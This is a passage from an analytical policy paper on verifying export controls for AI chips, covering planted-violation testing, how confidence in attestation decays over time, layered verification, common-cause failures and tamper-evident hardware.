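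An official who reviews location alarms faces a similar problem. If network congestion causes nearly all of 10,000 alarms a year and only 10 come from smuggling, one alarm in 1,000 is real. BIS would have to add about 516 plants for one alarm in 20 to be either smuggling or a plant. Moving 516 real GPUs would be expensive, but adding simulated alarms to the official's list would cost little. Simulated alarms would test only the official, so BIS would also need to move some real GPUs to test the chips, servers and software that produce the alarms.

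### How many plants are enough

One missed plant is enough to show that a hole exists. Showing that a safeguard is reliable takes many more. If it catches only 95% of a certain kind of violation, the chance that it catches 59 plants in a row is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. With a lower catch rate, the chance would be smaller still. If the safeguard catches all 59, BIS can therefore be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of that kind of violation. The table gives the number of plants needed for other catch rates, also with 95% confidence.

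| Catch rate to show | Plants needed if none is missed | Plants needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

BIS should choose the number of planted violations and the allowed misses before it starts, because an agency that keeps adding plants until it likes the result will overstate its confidence. Allowing no misses is also a harsh standard, since a safeguard that catches 98% of violations has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 plants.

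The calculation assumes that the planted violations are independent and resemble real violations of that kind. Fifty-nine GPUs on one truck would be little more than a single test, and 59 shipments through one well-run port would provide little evidence about detection at other ports.

### A testing programme for chips

Suppose Congress asks GAO to test the controls on GPUs in Malaysia so that BIS does not evaluate its own controls, just as Gujarat's polluters should not have chosen their own auditors. GAO plans to plant 59 violations of each of two kinds.

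In the first kind, a GPU registered in Kuala Lumpur moves to an undeclared site in Japan that GAO controls. Tokyo is about 5,300 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal would take at least 35 milliseconds to get there and back. A landmark server that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds should fail the GPU. GAO counts the violation as caught only if BIS opens a case within 30 days, because an alert can't stop smuggling unless someone acts on it.

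In the second kind, a shell company registers a GPU to an invented customer. The GPU stays where it should be and passes every location check, so only someone who investigates the customer can detect the planted violation.

GAO used replicas in its 2009 export test, but it would need real GPUs here because replicas cannot sign replies. At $30,000 each, 59 GPUs would cost about $1.8 million, though GAO could resell them. It should not use the same machine too often, because staff might learn its serial number, as airport screeners learned to recognise the test bag.

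Only a few people would know about the planted violations: the GAO team, a government lawyer who had authorised the moves in writing, one official in each host country, and one senior BIS official who could stop a raid. NVIDIA would not know, because it runs the service that is supposed to detect them. GAO would seal a record of each planted violation in advance and reveal it once BIS opened a case or the 30 days ran out, before anyone punished an innocent data centre.

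Suppose BIS catches all 59 of the moved GPUs but only 40 of the 59 false customers. It can then trust the location alarms to detect ordinary moves, but it probably misses between 22% and 45% of such false customers. BIS and the congressional committees should get the full results. A public report could give the totals but leave out descriptions of the 19 shell companies that BIS missed, because smugglers would copy them.

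The same approach could test human inspectors. GAO could put ten dummy servers among the real ones in a cooperating company's warehouse and see whether a visiting export officer noticed. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, smugglers have already tried to pass off thousands of dummy servers as real ones.

### Plants and secret breaks

The GPUs in Japan would fail the timing check because they work normally but are in the wrong place. A smuggler with a copied key could pass the check, so BIS could catch all 59 planted violations and still miss every GPU the smuggler moved.

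Suppose smugglers move 1,000 GPUs a year, 700 by methods that GAO has tested and 300 by a secret break. If BIS catches 95% of the first group and none of the second, it catches 665 of the 1,000, or about 67%. That share would probably fall as more smugglers switched to the break.

Testers can only plant violations they have thought of. Tau and Whelan (2025), in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, looked for two signals planted in LIGO's data and confirmed the second only with a deeper search at the exact settings used to create it. Searching that deeply everywhere would have taken too much computing power, and someone looking for a secret violation would not know which settings to check.

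GAO could, however, simulate a broken safeguard without knowing how to break one. NVIDIA might make a test GPU that reported it was in Kuala Lumpur while it was in Japan. This would show whether electricity records, customs data or inspectors' visits would reveal the false location. But NVIDIA would know about the test, and a GPU designed to send false reports would be valuable to any smuggler who stole it.

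### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, says the trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, which were Dell and Super Micro machines with NVIDIA and AMD chips. Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) adds that the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions* names BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations as the agencies involved. Fortune (2025) notes that American police have used trackers this way for decades, though their use on chips is relatively new.

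These trackers differ from planted violations, which GAO commits itself to see whether anyone notices. Investigators use trackers to follow violations that somebody else may be committing. A tester can calculate a catch rate from planted violations because it knows how many there were. Investigators can't calculate one from trackers because they put them in shipments they already suspected. Even if half of those shipments went to China, the share for all shipments could still be tiny.

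But unlike an ordinary planted violation, a tracker can reveal a secret break. If a tracker inside a server shows that it is in Shenzhen while the GPU beside it reports a location in Malaysia, one of the locations is wrong, and BIS could see this without knowing how the smuggler had broken the safeguard. BIS would have to compare the two locations routinely, including for randomly chosen shipments, because a smuggler with an effective break might never become a suspect.

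Smugglers can defeat trackers too. A tracker in the packaging is lost when somebody repacks the servers, as a logistics company allegedly did in the Supermicro case. A smuggler who finds a tracker could also leave it in Malaysia, which would give BIS more false assurance.

### Planting violations under a treaty

When GAO's forged licence reached the FBI, the agencies involved could sort out the misunderstanding among themselves. If Chinese monitors found unregistered American GPUs, they might not believe an American official who said it was only a test. A state that had cheated could make the same excuse.

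A sealed record would help to distinguish tests from real violations. The treaty's inspectorate could record each planted violation in advance and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later change. The inspectorate would have to choose the tests itself, because a state that wrote its own records could list its real violations as tests. It could also limit the tests to, say, 100 GPUs a year. That is far below the 100,000 that gave a decisive lead in the earlier example, so even a state that abused every test would gain little.

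Members could agree in the treaty to accept up to that many plants without notice, and the number in any year could be zero, as at LIGO. They could also promise to report a suspected violation privately to the inspectorate and wait 48 hours before announcing it, which would give the inspectorate time to open its records before a plant caused a crisis. But if the violation was real and someone leaked the report, the cheat would have two days to hide the evidence.

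Keeping the plants secret would be difficult, because the inspectorate's staff would come from the member states. A government with advance warning could pretend to discover the planted GPUs and appear vigilant. A government could also find a plant through its spies but not report it, to avoid exposing them. The inspectorate would then wrongly record a miss.

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, avoids most of these problems by testing laboratories openly. Laboratories that want to analyse its samples have to identify the chemicals in test samples it sends them. Because the laboratories know it is a test, the results measure their skill but not how alert they would be on an ordinary day.

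## How much confidence attestation deserves, and how fast it should fall

GAO's planted violations would show how often a safeguard catches ordinary smuggling, but not whether some smuggler has copied a key. BIS would still have to decide how much to trust a clean report from a data centre that nobody has tested. That depends on how likely a cheater is to have a way to defeat the safeguard, and this likelihood rises as the chips age.

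### What one clean report is worth

Suppose a compliant data centre passes a check 99% of the time and fails the rest because of network trouble. A cheat without a break passes 2% of the time, by luck, and a cheat with a break always passes. If b is the chance that a cheat holds a break, the chance that a cheat passes is

b + 0.02(1 − b)

The weight of a clean report is its likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier it is to come from a compliant data centre than from a cheat:

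LR = 0.99 / [b + 0.02(1 − b)]

The ratio is 49.5 if no cheat has a break (b = 0), 33 if b is 1%, and 2.4 if b is 40%.

After a clean report, BIS can divide the odds of cheating by this ratio. If it initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a data centre is cheating, the odds are 1 to 9. With b at 10%, the ratio is 8.4, so a clean report lowers the odds to (1/9) / 8.4, or about 0.013, which is a 1.3% chance of cheating. The table assumes the same initial 10% chance throughout.

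| Chance that a cheat holds a break (b) | Likelihood ratio of one clean report | Chance of cheating after one report | Limit on the ratio from any number of reports | Limit on how low the chance of cheating can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 0.3% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.4 | 1.3% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 4.4% | 2.5 | 4.3% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 data centres cheat, and ten of those 100 have a way to break the attestation. About 891 of the 900 compliant data centres pass, as do all ten cheats that can break the attestation and about two of the other 90. BIS then has about 903 clean reports, about 12 of them from cheats. The check has exposed nearly all the cheats that can't break the attestation, but none of the ten that can.

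### Why more reports stop helping

Another round of checks would probably catch the two lucky cheats, but the ten with a break would pass again. After n clean reports in a row, the likelihood ratio is

LR = 0.99ⁿ / [b + (1 − b) × 0.02ⁿ]

The numerator of this fraction cannot exceed 1 and the denominator cannot fall below b, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/b. When b is 10%, that limit is 10, and the ratio is 8.4 after one report, 9.8 after two and 8.9 after 12 monthly reports. An official who treated the 12 reports as independent would raise 8.4 to the 12th power and get a ratio of more than 100 billion.

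The same mistake occurs in computing. Cryptographic software often needs large prime numbers, and each round of a common test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of a wrong answer should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. However, *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) points out that a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. The paper estimates the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the advertised risk, and extra rounds do not reduce it.

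Gunn and colleagues also show that perfect agreement can lower confidence. They consider witnesses who each pick the same suspect from a police line-up. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up was biased against the suspect, and guilt and innocence were initially equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%. It starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses, because so much agreement suggests a biased line-up.

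A long run of clean attestation reports can become evidence of cheating. With b at 10% and daily checks, the likelihood ratio drops below 1 after about 230 consecutive passes, meaning the record then favours cheating, because a compliant data centre would very probably have had a false alarm by then. A perfect year would raise the chance of cheating from 10% to about 30%. BIS should not raid data centres on this basis, because network trouble tends to cluster, so an honest site with a good connection could easily pass every day, and a careful forger could fake an occasional failure. But officials should not treat a perfect record as stronger evidence of compliance than the 1/b limit allows.

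### Counting breaks among cheats

The value of b has to be estimated from cheats, not from all users. In the example, ten of 1,000 data centres hold a break, which is 1% of all data centres but 10% of the cheats. An official who used the 1% figure would put the chance of cheating after a clean report at 0.3% instead of 1.3%. This mistake is easy to make because hardly any members of the public could break the chip, but that may not be true of people with $300 million worth of GPUs to smuggle.

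Large-scale cheaters are also more likely than small ones to have a break. If the ten with a break each divert 1,000 GPUs and the other 90 each divert ten, about 92% of the diverted GPUs belong to someone with a break. The likelihood ratio for a single GPU is then only about 1.1, so a clean report gives BIS almost no evidence about whether that GPU has been diverted.

A safeguard's clean reports can become less informative when it deters cheats who can't break it. Suppose 10 of 100 cheats can break the safeguard, and it scares off 80 of the other 90. Half of the remaining 20 can break it, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report falls from 8.4 to 1.9. The lower ratio is a reason to put less weight on the reports, but not necessarily to scrap the safeguard, since it still deterred 80 cheats.

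BIS will probably get different estimates of b from different experts. If three equally credible experts say 1%, 10% and 40%, BIS should average the estimates, which gives 17% and a likelihood ratio of 5.3. It should average b rather than the experts' likelihood ratios, which would average almost 15, because a cheat's chance of passing rises linearly with b. One well-informed pessimist should therefore substantially lower BIS's confidence in the reports.

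### How confidence falls with time

Even if a safeguard is sound on the day BIS adopts it, somebody may break it later. Let C₀ be BIS's confidence at the start that nobody has secretly broken the safeguard, and r the yearly rate at which secret breaks arise. After t years, without other evidence, the confidence should be

C(t) = C₀ × e^(−rt)

If confidence in attestation starts at 95% and the rate of breaks is 15% a year, confidence falls to 0.95 × e^(−0.45), or about 61%, after three years. This formula assumes a break can happen at any moment, so a 15% rate means about a 14% chance of a break within any one year. With a flat 15% chance each year, confidence would fall slightly further, to 58%.

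| Yearly rate of secret breaks | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 15% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| 30% | 70% | 39% | 21% |

The clean reports lose value at the same time. Suppose half of all cheats can obtain a break if one exists. At the start, b is half of 5%, or 2.5%, and a clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 22. Three years later, b is about 20% and the ratio is less than 5, so a report from the same GPU, with the same valid signature, deserves less than a quarter of the weight it did at the start.

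A constant rate is a simplification. The rate could jump when researchers publish a new technique, or when older GPUs become cheap enough for a smuggler to ruin a few dozen in a laboratory. It could also rise once BIS relaxes its other controls. If a chip stays in use for five years, BIS should probably expect the later years to be more dangerous.

### What a fresh report proves

New reports do not restore this confidence. The verifier's random challenge, or nonce, only rules out replays of old reports. According to *RFC 9334*, the attestation architecture from the internet standards body IETF, a matching nonce shows that the device signed its claims after the verifier generated the nonce. The claims themselves can be older, because a chip might measure its software at startup, store the result, and sign it weeks later when a challenge arrives.

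Attestation can show that a report is recent by using nonces, signed timestamps, or identifiers that a central service sends out at intervals. Nonces remain common, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026). All of these methods establish when somebody signed a report, but not who holds the key, so someone with a copied key can still produce a fresh report. The IETF warns that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise the device or the factory process that gives it a key.

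A firmware update helps if it closes the hole an attacker used, but a key copied before the update will still sign valid reports, so the chip would also need a new key. If the chip can generate one internally and never release the secret part, no factory has to handle the secret. Someone would still have to check that the new public key the maker certifies is the chip's and not the operator's. If the chip cannot change its key, it has to be replaced.

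A serious attempt to break the safeguard can restore some confidence. Suppose BIS's confidence has fallen to 61%, and it hires a laboratory that would find an existing break 80% of the time. If the laboratory finds nothing, the confidence should rise to

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.2) = 0.89

or 89%. Returning to 95% would take a laboratory with a 92% chance of success. Few laboratories could honestly promise that, given that about 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's chips.

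BIS can also check the GPUs instead of the safeguard. If inspectors find 59 randomly chosen GPUs exactly where their clean reports place them, BIS can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of clean reports are false, by the same arithmetic as for the 59 planted violations. This works even if BIS doesn't know how the safeguard might be broken. But the result applies only to the day of the inspection, and confidence starts to fall again afterward.

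### How long secret flaws last

No public data show how often people secretly break the safeguards on AI chips. The closest evidence concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to the vendor. Ablon's 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed 207 exploits (working methods of attack) that a private research group had accumulated from 2002 to 2016. The study treated the group as a stand-in for a government that stockpiles flaws.

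The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter were still secret after nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed only 5.7% of them. The group usually needed a month or less to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so an attacker could use most of these flaws for years.

These figures measure how long a flaw stays hidden once somebody has it, not the rate r at which new breaks arise. BIS can still use them to judge how much reassurance to take when no breaks have come to light. Suppose there are 1,000 safeguards, each starting with 95% confidence that it is intact and facing a 15% yearly rate of secret breaks, and that breaks stay hidden for 6.9 years on average. After three years, about 606 safeguards are intact, 307 are secretly broken and 87 have breaks that have come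 to light.

BIS has heard of no break in its own safeguard, so it can exclude the 87 whose breaks are public. Of the other 913, 606 are intact, which is 66%. The lack of bad news over three years therefore raises its confidence only from 61% to 66%. A lack of news is reassuring only when somebody would probably have noticed a break. If breaks came to light after one year on average, 293 would already be public, only 101 would still be secret, and BIS's confidence would be 86%.

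The RAND figures come from one group's data, and Ablon cautions that they apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the study counted flaws that became public, while critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often an adversary finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. BIS has the same problem, because smugglers do not publish the flaws they find.

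### Flaw discovery with AI in 2026

The RAND data end in 2016, when people did nearly all the searching for software flaws. By 2026, AI models had sped up that search and begun to find faults in the mathematics of cryptography, on which every attestation signature depends.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

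The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no working system was at risk. In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University, the institution of some of HAWK's designers, also describes the finding as a weakness in the scheme.

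This was a success for public review, because the flaw came out before anyone relied on HAWK. But it also means BIS can take less reassurance from past scrutiny. Two years without a better attack had seemed like good evidence that none was easy to find, yet one was then found in 60 hours. Anthropic expects that less-studied ciphers in use today may contain similar undiscovered weaknesses.

Checking the results can take longer than finding them. The same model took about a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed almost a month to convince themselves it was correct. A vendor with thousands of reported flaws has to check and repair all the serious ones, while a smuggler needs only one that works and can test it on a GPU they own.

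AI could raise both the rate of secret breaks and the rate at which they become public. If both rates in the earlier example doubled, then after three years 386 of the 1,000 safeguards would be intact, 374 secretly broken and 240 publicly broken. BIS's confidence after three quiet years would be 51%, down from 66%. Faster discovery by defenders does not make up for faster discovery by attackers, because a safeguard has to survive both. The best time for a vendor to use AI to look for flaws is before manufacture, when finding one raises the starting confidence without requiring a recall.

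### Why software rates carry over poorly to chips

RAND's numbers, even adjusted for AI, can't go straight into the decay formula for a GPU, because chips differ from ordinary software in ways that push the rates in opposite directions.

Anyone can attack a copy of a program, and hundreds of people can do so at once, but a physical attack on a GPU takes an expensive chip, specialised equipment and patience. Fewer people try, so breaks may arise more slowly, but with fewer honest researchers looking, a break may also stay hidden for longer. The flaw in Infineon's chips lasted 14 years, twice the average in RAND's collection.

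Programmers also remove software flaws they never knew about when they rewrite old code for other reasons. Flaws in silicon don't disappear this way because the circuits are fixed at manufacture.

The attackers also have different motives. The group in RAND's study collected flaws for general use, in products such as Windows and Linux. A chip smuggler can make a fortune by defeating one particular safeguard, which could lead to a much higher rate of breaks than a general search would.

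Attestation is partly software, however. The firmware that takes the measurements, the program that collects them and the vendor's verifier can all have software flaws, and AI can search the code for these without anyone opening a chip. BIS could estimate the annual rates of software and physical breaks separately, then add them. If the software rate is 10% and the physical rate is 5%, the total is 15%. A vendor could lower the software rate with better code and quick updates, but the physical rate would persist until the chips were replaced.

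Moving more of the safeguard into hardware would not remove the problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that hardware as complex as the software can be just as hard to validate, because the difficulty comes from design mistakes. Hardware can help if it forces designers to keep the safeguard simple.

### What years without a failure can prove

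A vendor might answer all this by pointing to its record. If a safeguard has run for three years without a known break, surely that counts for something. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much, for computers that control aircraft and other dangerous systems. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other knowledge of it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

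t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After three years without a failure, the chance of a fourth is 75%, of three more 50%, and of ten more 23%. In general, a failure-free period gives even odds of another of the same length. Engineers with no other evidence would have to watch an aircraft system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it even odds of running for another billion.

By this formula, experience alone would justify the 15% yearly rate only after about six failure-free years. No Blackwell or Vera Rubin GPU has been in use that long, so the rate in the example may be too optimistic.

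When 100,000 GPUs run for three years, they provide only three years of evidence about whether their design is flawed, because they would all share the flaw and one discovery could defeat them all. NVIDIA therefore cannot shorten the wait by counting this as 300,000 GPU-years. That count would be sensible for random faults such as worn-out fans, which affect one machine at a time.

The formula also assumes that someone would notice a failure. Engineers notice when an aircraft's computer stops, but a secretly broken safeguard keeps producing clean reports. If BIS has no independent way to detect a break, three years without a known failure may be no evidence that none occurred. The formula also assumes that the system's environment is steady, but a smuggler who learns from each failed attempt changes that environment.

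Strong confidence, including the 95% at the start of the decay model, therefore has to come from something other than the operating record, such as the vendor's history. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance of another success as (n + 1) / (n + 2), again for someone with no other knowledge. By this formula, four generations of chips with no broken safeguards would justify 83% confidence, and a vendor would need 18 to justify 95%.

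Detailed knowledge of a design can justify more confidence than these formulas do, but people have to judge how much more. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of such claims because they can rarely be made with certainty. Estimating b and r also takes judgement, since the formulas cannot supply them. But the formulas can stop an official from drawing a conclusion that a reasonable estimate doesn't support.

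### When nuclear inspectors measure again

Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide when an earlier measurement is too old to rely on. They cannot weigh every container of uranium every day, so they measure each one once, seal it, and leave cameras running. As long as the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, they have what they call "continuity of knowledge" and can assume that the contents have not changed.

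*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, by Bean, Blair and Pickett, describes a pattern much like the decay model. Confidence is highest just after a measurement and falls with time. Checking the seals or the camera footage raises it again, while an equipment failure lowers it at once. When confidence falls below a certain level, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and have to make a new one.

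Checks have to be frequent enough to catch a violation in progress. Bean and colleagues borrow the rule from digital sound recording that a recorder must sample a signal at least twice per cycle to capture it. If diverting reactor fuel would take a state 12 months, inspectors should check at least every six months. If a smuggler needed four weeks to move a data centre's GPUs abroad and set them up, BIS would want a check at least every two weeks. The check must also be one the smuggler cannot fake. Daily attestation would easily satisfy the sampling rule but still miss a smuggler with a copied key.

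The IAEA separates these two requirements in its glossary of safeguards terms. The chance of detecting a violation is the chance of selecting the right item multiplied by the chance of recognising that something is wrong with it. Attestation checks every GPU, so the chance of selection is 100%, but it cannot recognise a copied key, so the overall chance of detection is zero. An inspector who visits 5% of sites and recognises 95% of violations has only a 4.75% chance of catching a given smuggler, which is low but higher than attestation's chance against a copied key.

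Inspectors also disagree about how much confidence to lose when a device fails. Where the IAEA uses two devices, such as a seal and a camera, it requires both to work, agree with the operator's declarations and show no sign of tampering. If one fails, the inspectors lose continuity of knowledge even if the other is fine. Bean and colleagues would prefer a weighted average. If two equally important devices each gave 90% confidence and one failed, the average would fall from 90% to 45%, and inspectors could decide whether that was enough.

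The averaging rule could save inspectors some expensive visits after ordinary faults. For chips, the IAEA's stricter rule seems wiser, because a smuggler can choose which device fails. Neither rule is triggered by a secret compromise, because the compromised device still seems to work.

The IAEA is stricter still about equipment with a known compromise. If someone has compromised a component that is critical to a device's security, inspectors cannot draw conclusions from the device's data, even if the readings look normal. This rule does not cover devices that someone could have compromised, such as the machines vulnerable to the $1,000 attack of October 2025. A chip agency would need a rule for those machines too. Following the decay model, it could set a minimum level of confidence in advance and re-measure when the estimate falls below it.

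An inspector can establish what is in a container of uranium by weighing and analysing it, but no examination of a GPU can prove that nobody has copied its key, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The inspector can establish that the GPU is in the building, and perhaps what it is running, but would have to repeat the visit to know the same thing next year.

Re-measurement also requires access, which the host country can refuse. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. In June 2026, the IAEA had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium and said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect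 Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

The IAEA has told its members that it has lost its knowledge of the stockpile. By contrast, if a country stopped chip inspectors from visiting its data centres, clean attestation reports could keep arriving every day, and the relying party would have to work out for itself that they deserved less confidence each year.

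## Acting on evidence that may be false

If BIS's confidence in a safeguard has fallen from 95% to 61%, its officials still have to decide whether to approve the next shipment to Malaysia. Ignoring the safeguard's reports would waste useful evidence, but trusting them completely would be a large risk. Officials can reduce that risk by collecting evidence that does not come from the chips and by limiting how much depends on the safeguard's reports.

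### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification for a treaty. Each layer is a set of similar methods that could check compliance on its own if it worked fully.

| Layer | What it could show if the chips' own reports were false | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Nothing reliable | The owner can attack the chip |
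| Network taps, which sample the data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware, and encrypted traffic is useless without the key |
| Sensors for power or heat, with trusted computers that repeat parts of the declared work | More power use than the declared work needs | Small violations can hide within the measurement error |
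| Whistleblower programmes | Who broke the chips, or what they ran | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Messages, purchases or hidden sites | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

Suppose a smuggler sends a data centre's GPUs from Malaysia to China and answers the location checks with copied keys. The Malaysian site's electricity use should fall, and its technicians would see empty racks. A secretly rented GPU is harder to detect, because it stays in place and draws power as usual. Network taps might show that it was doing undeclared work, but power readings would help only if the operator had declared too little work to explain the power used. For example, an operator who declared 20 days of computation in a 30-day month, but whose power use stayed high throughout,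 would have to account for the other ten days.

Staff are a useful source because large AI projects need so many of them. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287 named contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254, according to the paper. Fewer people have the skills to break a chip. One academic interviewed for the paper estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, few enough for inspectors to give many of them a private chance to report. Staff reporting will become a weaker protection as AI takes over engineering work.

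### When one cause defeats several layers

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that every verification tool is imperfect, so states often have to combine tools that cover each other's weaknesses. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of violations. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same violation is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

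or 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single event defeats all three, which is called a common-cause failure. A government might, for example, order a data centre's guards, technicians and managers to cooperate with a cheat. The chance of a miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1%, about 51 times as high. The table shows how much various improvements would help.

| Change to the three layers | Chance that every layer misses |
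|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Halve each layer's own miss rate to 5% | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth layer exposed to the same cause | 5.0% |
| Cut the chance of the common cause to 1% | 1.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that the cause cannot affect | 0.5% |

BIS would therefore gain far more from one independent source of evidence than from better versions of the layers it already has.

It can be hard to notice that two checks could fail for the same reason. To check an operator's declared work, inspectors might repeat some of it on trusted computers. They would prefer to use the same model of chip, but if someone had built a backdoor into that model, it could falsify the repeat run too. Instead, the operator could convert the code to run on different hardware, or inspectors could simulate the chip, though one expert estimated that simulation costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

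### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. The method works best if the versions fail independently. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for this independence in an experiment published in 1986.

As Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and agreed not to discuss it with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked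 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at different universities still made the same mistakes, and the programmer with the most real-time experience wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

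Supporters of the method disputed the work, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned that their result covered one small problem and did not show that voting was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

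Chip safeguards from different companies can share weaknesses. For example, Intel's check of an NVIDIA B200 depends on the same key as NVIDIA's own check, so BIS should treat approval from both as little more evidence than approval from one.

Testing is unlikely to prove that layers are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where extreme reliability is required, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify the assumption. To show with 95% confidence that three layers together miss no more than 0.1% of violations, BIS would need about 3,000 planted violations, all of them caught.

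BIS could instead check each pair of layers for shared causes of failure, such as a stolen key, bribed manager or compromised supplier that would defeat both. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a treaty system, proposes removing such causes by building network taps from several simple devices with different supply chains and comparing their results.

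Extra layers have drawbacks. If each of three layers raises a false alarm at 1% of honest sites a month, BIS would have to investigate about 30 of every 1,000 honest sites each month, compared with ten for a single layer. Precise monitoring could also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors, and operators would worry that these could be used to steal their secrets.

### Hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it

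Ansari prefers tamper-evident hardware, such as a server with a seal that shows when someone has cut it, to supposedly tamper-proof hardware because the right defence depends on the attacker. A company avoiding licence fees will mostly attack the software, while a rich smuggling group might also attack some chips physically. The hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than complying to deter either of them. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat any individual chip, but altering thousands one by one would be very expensive. Hardware meant to constrain states should therefore leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find.

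Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and an operator has tampered with 100 of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random and always recognise tampering, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered GPU. If the operator has tampered with only one, the chance is 3%. Without inspections, the chance is zero in both cases. Tamper evidence therefore works better against mass smuggling than against a spy who needs a single compromised chip.

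Inspecting chips for tampering also fails when an attack leaves no visible signs. An attacker might extract a key without damaging the chip. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it could affect a whole production run and leave every seal intact.

*A system overview* treats seals more cautiously, as just one layer of defence. Its author expects that full protection against a highly capable opponent may never be possible, and wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment and inspectors to check random samples. Being caught once can be enough to defeat a cheat who has to stay hidden, but the cheat can practise on copies of the equipment first. Constant watching is safer than occasional inspection, but it costs more and requires a host country to accept foreign monitors in its data centres.

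### Caps on what one safeguard can justify

BIS can limit its losses by capping the number of GPUs it exports because of one safeguard. Suppose it will accept an expected 10,000 GPUs in the wrong hands, and assumes pessimistically that a secret break would lose all of them. If q is the chance of a break, the cap is

10,000 / q

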